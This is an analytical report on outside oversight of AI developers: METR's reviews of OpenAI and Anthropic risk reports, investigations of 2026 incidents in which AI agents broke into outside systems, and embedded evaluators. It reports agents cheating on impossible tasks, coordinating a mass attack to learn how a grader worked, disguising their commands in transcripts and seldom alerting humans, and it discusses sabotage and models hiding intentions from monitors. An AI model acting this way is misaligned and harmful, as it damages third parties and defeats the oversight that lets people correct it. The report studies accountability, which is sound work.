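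Even when a regulator follows the CSB's advice, the change may not last. The CSB had asked the EPA since 2014 to make chemical plants use outside auditors, and in 2024 the EPA began requiring this after a reportable accident. In 2026 the EPA proposed to abolish or weaken this requirement and several others. The CSB (2026) objected that companies' own audits often miss systematic problems. It pointed to a Honeywell plant in Louisiana where a toxic release killed a worker in 2021, equipment exploded in 2023, and another release seriously injured a worker in 2024. Honeywell had audited the plant itself in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Had the 2024 rule been in force, an outside auditor would have done the 2023 audit and might have found the problem in time to prevent the 2024 accident.

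The CSB may not survive either. The White House has proposed closing it several times. According to Fisher Phillips' *Chemical Safety Board Likely to Shut Down*, the administration complained, among other things, that the CSB recommends policies it has "no authority to create or enforce," although Congress designed it that way. In January 2026, Congress kept its funding at about $14 million for the year, as NSPE, an engineers' society, reported. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* sets out the president's proposal to give it nothing the following year. The CSB was still working in September 2026, when it published its findings on an explosion that did $95 million of damage at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*).

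### What AI development has in common with aviation

The NTSB benefits from conditions that its legal powers did not create, and AI development has only some of them.

Air accidents are hard to hide. The panel from the Alaska Airlines flight landed in a schoolteacher's garden. An AI model that misbehaves inside a developer's systems may leave no trace except in logs that the developer controls and can delete. Aviation has a smaller version of this problem, because cockpit voice recorders can record over the sound of an accident. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* notes that the agency asked for longer recordings in 2018, but the Alaska Airlines investigators still lost the cockpit audio in 2024. Similar investigations of AI incidents would therefore need rules about keeping logs as well as a right to see them.

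Aviation also has a regulator that can act quickly. The FAA grounded similar Boeing aircraft the day after the panel blew out. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That March, the NTSB made two urgent recommendations to separate helicopters from airliners there, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. Broader reform was slower. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in its final report in January 2026, but six months later it complained that many of the serious safety gaps remained. According to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*, the Senate and House had passed different bills and had not agreed on a final version.

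The United States has no equivalent of the FAA for AI, so an investigator would have to address most recommendations to the developers themselves. The NTSB's non-federal recipients accept its recommendations at a high rate, but AI developers might not, because they would have less to fear from refusing. An aircraft manufacturer knows that the FAA could turn a recommendation into a binding order, and may comply partly for that reason.

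Airlines share an interest in safety because a crash can make passengers nervous about every airline. AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding a disaster that turns the public against all of them. They also train their models in similar ways, so the others could learn from one company's failure. However, they guard the details of their training as trade secrets. The NTSB's party system might still work if investigators included the developer, the cloud provider and the affected customer, but not the developer's direct competitors.

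Finding the cause of an AI accident could be harder. Investigators were able to show that four bolts were missing from an aircraft, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to a particular part of its training. AI accident investigators could still find out who approved the model's release, which warnings staff raised and whether someone turned off a safeguard. The CSB already looks for organisational causes like these. It blamed poor communication and delayed maintenance, for example, for a fatal leak at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010.

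## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety reports

Outsiders can examine an AI developer's safety claims before anything goes wrong, whereas accident investigators start work afterwards. These claims often appear in a risk report, the developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards suffice. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began to let METR criticise drafts of such work and publish its comments. Unlike the NTSB, METR can't subpoena documents or witnesses, so it sees only what the company agrees to show it.

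### METR's review of OpenAI's tests

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and retrain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could train such a model to ignore its safety rules, and that the company could not then withdraw it or add safeguards. OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself before the release, training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to get better at biology and hacking. It then tested whether the model's abilities reached the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High.

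OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method. METR read an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model, then questioned the researchers. OpenAI limited the recommendations it would consider to those that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve or add to the tests, and were feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of these guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

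METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It later judged how many OpenAI had carried out:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent | Less urgent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

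OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR's figures add up to eight. OpenAI may have counted the sixth urgent request, which METR considered only partly met.

The overall rate of 47% is a poor summary of these results because OpenAI carried out most of the urgent recommendations and few of the others. That was a sensible priority with only 14 days. But the time limit ruled out any recommendation that would take longer, so the rate doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated more demanding advice.

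METR was particularly concerned about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so ProtocolQA might decide whether OpenAI classified a model as High. An old version of the test had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran all the models on it. It also trained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, which made its simulated attack a more serious attempt to reach High.

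At least for this release, these were changes in what OpenAI's staff did, which is the fourth of the five levels of response. METR shares the credit with the other reviewers, and OpenAI might have found some of the problems without any of them. The changes made no difference to the decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model fell short of High even after the extra training, and the company released it.

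METR's most important request may have been the one OpenAI only partly met, which was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" covering test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the model, but not whether the results should have stopped the release or whether OpenAI had changed a threshold after seeing the scores.

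### Successive drafts of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025 and described it as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose. The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or planting flaws in code. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed.

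METR found fewer issues with Anthropic's sabotage risk report as Anthropic revised it. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. A significant issue is one that casts real doubt on a claim without threatening the report's main conclusion.

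This doesn't mean that Anthropic fixed 11 problems. Some of the 12 issues in the published review were new, so more than 11 of the original issues had been dropped. But Anthropic seems to have settled some of them by explaining things to METR privately, which would have satisfied METR without improving the public report. An internal team at Anthropic was also reviewing the drafts, so its criticism may have prompted some of the revisions.

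METR's influence is clearest in a correction to Anthropic's account of how it had trained the models. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to keep such intentions out of its reasoning, which would falsely reassure anyone who monitors it. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

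Even this was a change in a document, the third level of response. People were already using the models, and a more accurate account of their training did not make the models safer. A change in practice would mean that Anthropic trained later models differently. METR had recommended this and welcomed the steps Anthropic had suggested towards it, but those suggestions were closer to a promise than to a change in practice.

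METR's next review gives a rough idea of how much had changed. In October 2025, METR had warned that a model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better as a result. It had also recommended that Anthropic develop ways to establish the upper limits of more capable models' abilities. METR's main objections to the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned the same two subjects. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had not analysed in depth how awareness of being tested affected the model, and that its main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees.

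Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR received Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. After reviewing the revised report that Anthropic returned on 3 March, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues, along with one that it had already settled with Anthropic in private. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, although other stages of training could also produce them. In February, METR "mostly" agreed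 with Anthropic's claim that its current training methods were relatively unlikely to produce such goals, and in March it agreed without that qualification.

In both reviews, METR concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. Six days was long enough to improve an argument but probably not to run major new experiments. Some of METR's recommendations in March would require Anthropic to change its practices, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Wider coverage in a later report would be better evidence of METR's influence than a shorter list of issues.

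METR published both reviews and recommended the February one, because it covers the report as METR first received it. Publishing both is a good practice that other monitors could copy, because anyone can compare the reviews and see which criticisms Anthropic acted on. A final review alone would have made the original report look better than it was.

METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) no longer raised the miscount but still described the argument as inadequate. METR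 nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

That August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) Two months later, METR published its assessment of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

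Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which limited what they could check. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, on the presumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in its argument, but can't easily tell whether the company left out something worse.

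### Whether a review has changed a release

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly came too late to affect a release. Opus 4.6 had been available to the public for weeks by the time METR finished. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because those weeks had passed without a major incident. The absence of incidents is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but a reviewer advising on whether to release a model would not have it.

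The closest thing to an exception is Apollo Research's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic released the finished model in May 2025, it disclosed that Apollo had found the early version unusually deceptive and had advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic said it had since dealt with the problem. The public therefore never received the version Apollo objected to, but developers normally keep training early versions, so Anthropic would probably have changed this one anyway. Anthropic later allowed METR to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen. Confidentiality agreements can require evaluators to get a developer's consent before they compare notes about its model, though they should not need it.

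In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a model's release and cited a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The review may well have been internal. After one of its agents broke into another AI company's systems, OpenAI also said that week that it would slow its development of new models. The break-in is a more obvious explanation for the delay than any outsider's advice.

### Control over what reviewers publish

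Developers have some good reasons to keep evidence confidential. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It would rather show this material to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. In return for access to confidential material, METR has usually had to let the developer check its text before publication.

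| METR's review | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, October 2025 | Withhold approval of METR's post | METR removed one passage |
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Check METR's text before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redact the review or veto it | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report, October 2026 | Redact the review or veto it | Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |

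The passage that METR removed at OpenAI's request was more important than it appears in the table. It mentioned differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft, to explain how OpenAI had responded to METR's request for clear thresholds. OpenAI wanted the passage removed because it treats drafts as confidential. But comparing drafts provides some of the best evidence of what a reviewer achieved, as the two Opus 4.6 reviews show, so OpenAI's rule made it harder for the public to judge whether the review had worked.

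METR did disclose this edit, and it now opens its reviews with a redaction statement, a public note on whether the developer removed material and whether the removal affects the conclusions. Readers can then see whether the published evidence is incomplete, though not what is missing.

METR also used such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote private reports, and the companies then approved what it could disclose. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a joint assessment, a company with embarrassing results might also try to drop out before publication. An evaluator could guard against this by announcing at the start which companies are taking part.

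A veto is more dangerous than a redaction, because the public may never learn that a vetoed review existed. Anthropic reduced this danger in early 2026 by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

The terms had improved by November 2026. According to the redaction statement in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing information. In a companion report from inside the company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence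 that METR had found most informative.

### Do these reviews give developers too much credibility?

A developer looks more trustworthy when it can say METR reviewed its report, but critics argue that METR is too close to the companies to justify that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses developers' money but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

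Gyges also points to ties through charitable funders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025, used to run the charity now called Coefficient Giving, which funded the organisation METR split off from. These ties don't show that METR went easy on him, but under stricter professional standards someone else would probably have reviewed the report.

Gyges gives the least weight to the last objection, that METR knows Anthropic can end its access at any time. This objection may matter more than the one about friendships, because it would also apply to a reviewer with no social ties to the company. If a reviewer softened a criticism to keep access, no redaction statement would reveal it.

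In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR defended checks of its text before publication as a reasonable condition for seeing sensitive material. It understood the checks as a way to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. It made similar statements about its conclusions in the gpt-oss review and in October 2026. METR's *Updates* reports that it secured commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which may allow it to hire more reviewers.

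METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk each time. We would expect this if the models posed little risk, but also if METR were a lenient reviewer, so its verdicts alone can't show whether it is lenient. The best evidence that METR is willing to embarrass a developer is its May 2026 review, in which it said that Anthropic had not made its case. But that review also shows how a reviewer can help a developer that has argued badly. METR supplied evidence that Anthropic's report lacked, and a hurried reader might remember only that METR agreed the risk was very low.

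METR has had to take a lot on trust, a weakness that has little to do with its friendships. In 2025 it wanted to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. UN experts also insist on private contact when they visit prisons. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence about a company of that size. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

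Reviews by other groups would help show whether METR is unusually lenient. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm. If two reviewers examined the same report separately, the public could learn something from any disagreement between them.

Even a completely independent reviewer would struggle to verify that a model is safe. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Better science will take time, but a developer could, before testing a model, state publicly which results would lead it to hold the model back. A reviewer could then check whether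 the developer kept its word.

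## Investigations after AI agents broke into outside systems

METR's reviews of risk reports dealt mainly with what models might do. In the summer of 2026, it also had to find out what some models had already done, after OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into another company's systems. This work was closer to an accident investigation, but METR still depended on OpenAI for its evidence. Anthropic then found that its own models had also broken into outside systems, including in one incident it discovered while collecting records for METR.

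### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of their tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first sign of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

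### The access METR wanted and the access it got

On 28 July, METR set out how outsiders should investigate incidents like this. It wanted them to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents had deceived people or colluded. It also wanted them to look for the cause in the models' training and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but said a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

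OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three agreed on 29 July to answer seven questions, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), and published their findings on 26 August in a report of more than 90 pages.

| | What METR said investigators need | What OpenAI allowed |
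|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Questions | What happened, what caused it and whether the fixes would work | Seven agreed questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation |
| Models | The ability to run every model involved | No use of the main model involved |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly all from one week |
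| Staff | Interviews | Staff answered questions |
| Training | Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents from training were out of scope |

The investigators still got more access than the single two-day visit OpenAI had first planned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and the company invited them back in early August to clear these up. After they noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Reporting the gaps in writing seems to have led OpenAI to share more data, although it could have refused both times.

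OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The private version quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said in their redaction statement that, apart from these quotations and any removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

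### What the investigators found

OpenAI had already given a partial account at Black Hat, a security conference. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, reported that the agents had built message boards, and that some appeared to recognise that they were going beyond the test but carried on. It said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, which was also the motive OpenAI gave when it first disclosed the break-in.

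Wijk and colleagues found a different motive. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. In fact, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have tried to prevent a repeat by hiding them better. An agent that tries to fool its grader is a more general problem, because developers also use automated grading to train models and to judge whether they are safe.

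The report also showed that the attack was organised. About 1,200 agents used the main message board. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of that work. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their "peers". According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human.

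### What they could not answer

From the start, OpenAI had excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation, and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore describe how the agents behaved in July, but they couldn't trace that behaviour to its origins in training or judge whether OpenAI was doing enough to stop it. METR had put both questions on its list the day before the work began. Without the main model, the investigators also couldn't test how readily it would do the same again in a similar situation.

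Signs of trouble also appeared outside the agreed dates. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks.

Even within those dates, the evidence posed problems that more time might not have fixed and that an investigator with full legal powers would also have faced. Some agents had learned to disguise their commands, so the transcript showed a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, always on a small scale. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

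### Was the investigation independent?

Senator Richard Blumenthal, relying on the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed access to only one week of data. This is close to right, because although OpenAI had formally set a period of 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, virtually all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. According to Common Dreams, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. Such an agency would not have to rely on a company's goodwill.

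The investigators thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them investigate while its own staff were still working out what had happened, and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledged that these concerns affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages they would have written differently otherwise.

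The critics are more convincing about the investigation's scope than about its findings. OpenAI decided which events the investigators could examine, and as with Meta's Oversight Board, the company had the most influence through limiting what its monitor could consider. If OpenAI had also controlled the conclusions, it would probably not have published that hundreds of its agents had knowingly joined an attack, or that its first account of their motive was wrong.

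### How much of the response was due to the investigation?

Politicians began to respond to the break-in itself, before the investigators had started work. On 23 July, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on a bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six members of the House of Representatives proposed another that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell used the incident to discuss the need for stronger federal testing. On 31 July, an open letter published by the campaign group Public Citizen, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), asked Congress to investigate.

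OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week as the investigators' report, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Wijk and colleagues say their work partly informed OpenAI's report, so they can claim some credit for what it disclosed, though they did not see it before publication or check its claims. There is less reason to credit them with OpenAI's changes in practice, because their investigation did not cover the planned fixes.

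The investigation had a clearer effect on Congress in September. Blumenthal cited the report in his letter and used its limits as a reason to demand more from OpenAI. The next day, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a Senate investigation of the incident. But the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* connected his decision to a wider backlash against AI companies, which had grown that week after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone. The METR report probably improved the senators' questions, but they had other reasons to ask about the incident.

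Two METR staff also took its findings directly to senators. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed Cotra among the speakers for a private briefing on 16 September. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a hearing that Hawley chaired on attacks by AI agents. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done.

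*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the same hearing. Senator Hawley argued there that developers should have to pay for damage their systems cause. Congress, unlike METR, can impose liability and subpoena records that OpenAI did not show the investigators. So far, the senators have produced letters, questions and a hearing, but no changes in how OpenAI works.

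Anthropic also promised evaluators wider access in September. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun reviewing its August risk report under the older arrangements, and they expected METR's future work to have different terms. The investigation at OpenAI may have encouraged Anthropic's promise, but by then Anthropic also had its own incidents to explain.

The lawsuits concern the attack, not the investigators' findings about it. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". California also sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

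Lawsuits like these could make the next investigation harder to arrange. Unlike the NTSB's conclusions, METR's have no legal protection from being used in lawsuits, so a developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to invite outsiders to write a detailed report on what went wrong.

### How Anthropic found a fourth incident

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model then used login details from one of those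 systems to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found the missing ones, which revealed a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January, about seven months before anyone at the company knew.

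Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. As Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the same outside partner had built all four exercises.

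METR had not begun its investigation when Anthropic found the fourth incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, still described METR's review as something the company was planning. METR therefore influenced Anthropic before asking any questions or making any recommendations.

Part of the explanation is that a company has to work out what records it has before it can hand over a complete set, and it may notice some that it overlooked. This can happen even if nobody at the company fears criticism, and it seems to be how Anthropic found the missing transcripts. Anthropic had already finished its search and published the results, so it might not have looked again without METR. Its account is fairly convincing evidence, because the company had to admit that its first search had failed.

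Anthropic may have widened its search because METR was going to see transcripts from outside the dates of the known incidents, and it would have been embarrassing if METR had found a fifth incident first. But Anthropic had also just learned that its original search was unreliable, which was reason enough to run a better one.

METR deserves less credit for the changes that Anthropic announced on 31 August. The company said it had improved its monitoring, secured the environments where it trains and tests models, and set stricter requirements for outside partners. These are changes in practice if Anthropic carried them out, but it presented them as a response to the incidents and would have needed most of them even without METR's investigation.

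Anthropic also changed its mind about why the incidents had happened. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When its researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and attributed this to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. It may have been more careful the second time because METR would see the same transcripts, but extra time and better methods could also explain the change.

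Advance notice can also help a company hide evidence, which is why anti-torture inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced. A developer that assembles its own evidence could leave out the worst transcripts, and METR might never notice. Anthropic disclosed what it found, but a monitor can't count on every developer to do that. Access to the full archive would let METR check for missing transcripts.

Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards this. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, although both sides must agree to any extension. These terms are some evidence that the investigators' work at OpenAI set a good precedent, as they had hoped, though Anthropic may have had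 other reasons for offering them.

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November. By late November, METR had still not listed a report on the incidents among its updates.

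## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 could not examine how the company's training had produced agents that would join an attack. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators much wider access. These embedded evaluators would work inside the company with something like an employee's view of its systems. So far Anthropic seems to have let evaluators see more than OpenAI has, but it also removed most of the key evidence from METR's first major report on what its evaluators saw there.

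### What the two companies promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wanted every leading developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Its risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

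The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in seems to have influenced this pledge. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and he linked to the investigators' report when he called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective". He mentioned that the agents had targeted the grader, which OpenAI had left out when it first explained their motive. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which he could see for himself at Anthropic. METR staff had started working inside Anthropic a month before the essay came out, so the pledge partly extended an existing arrangement.

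Sam Altman promised the same day that independent evaluators would have similar, "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's pledge probably did more to prompt this promise than any evaluator could have. Amodei describes this kind of pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he claims that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But a rival can match a promise of access far more easily than it can match the access itself.

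"Employee-like" is also a vague term, since a salesperson and the head of a training team are both employees. The Fortune journalist Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent, but Anthropic could still end it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objected that METR can't check Anthropic in the way that a government regulator can check a bank. This criticism is fair, because a developer that shut out METR would only be breaking a promise, not defying the state as a bank would be if it shut out its supervisor.

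### The terms of access

Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished model also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere its staff use the model, or how managers respond to a warning.

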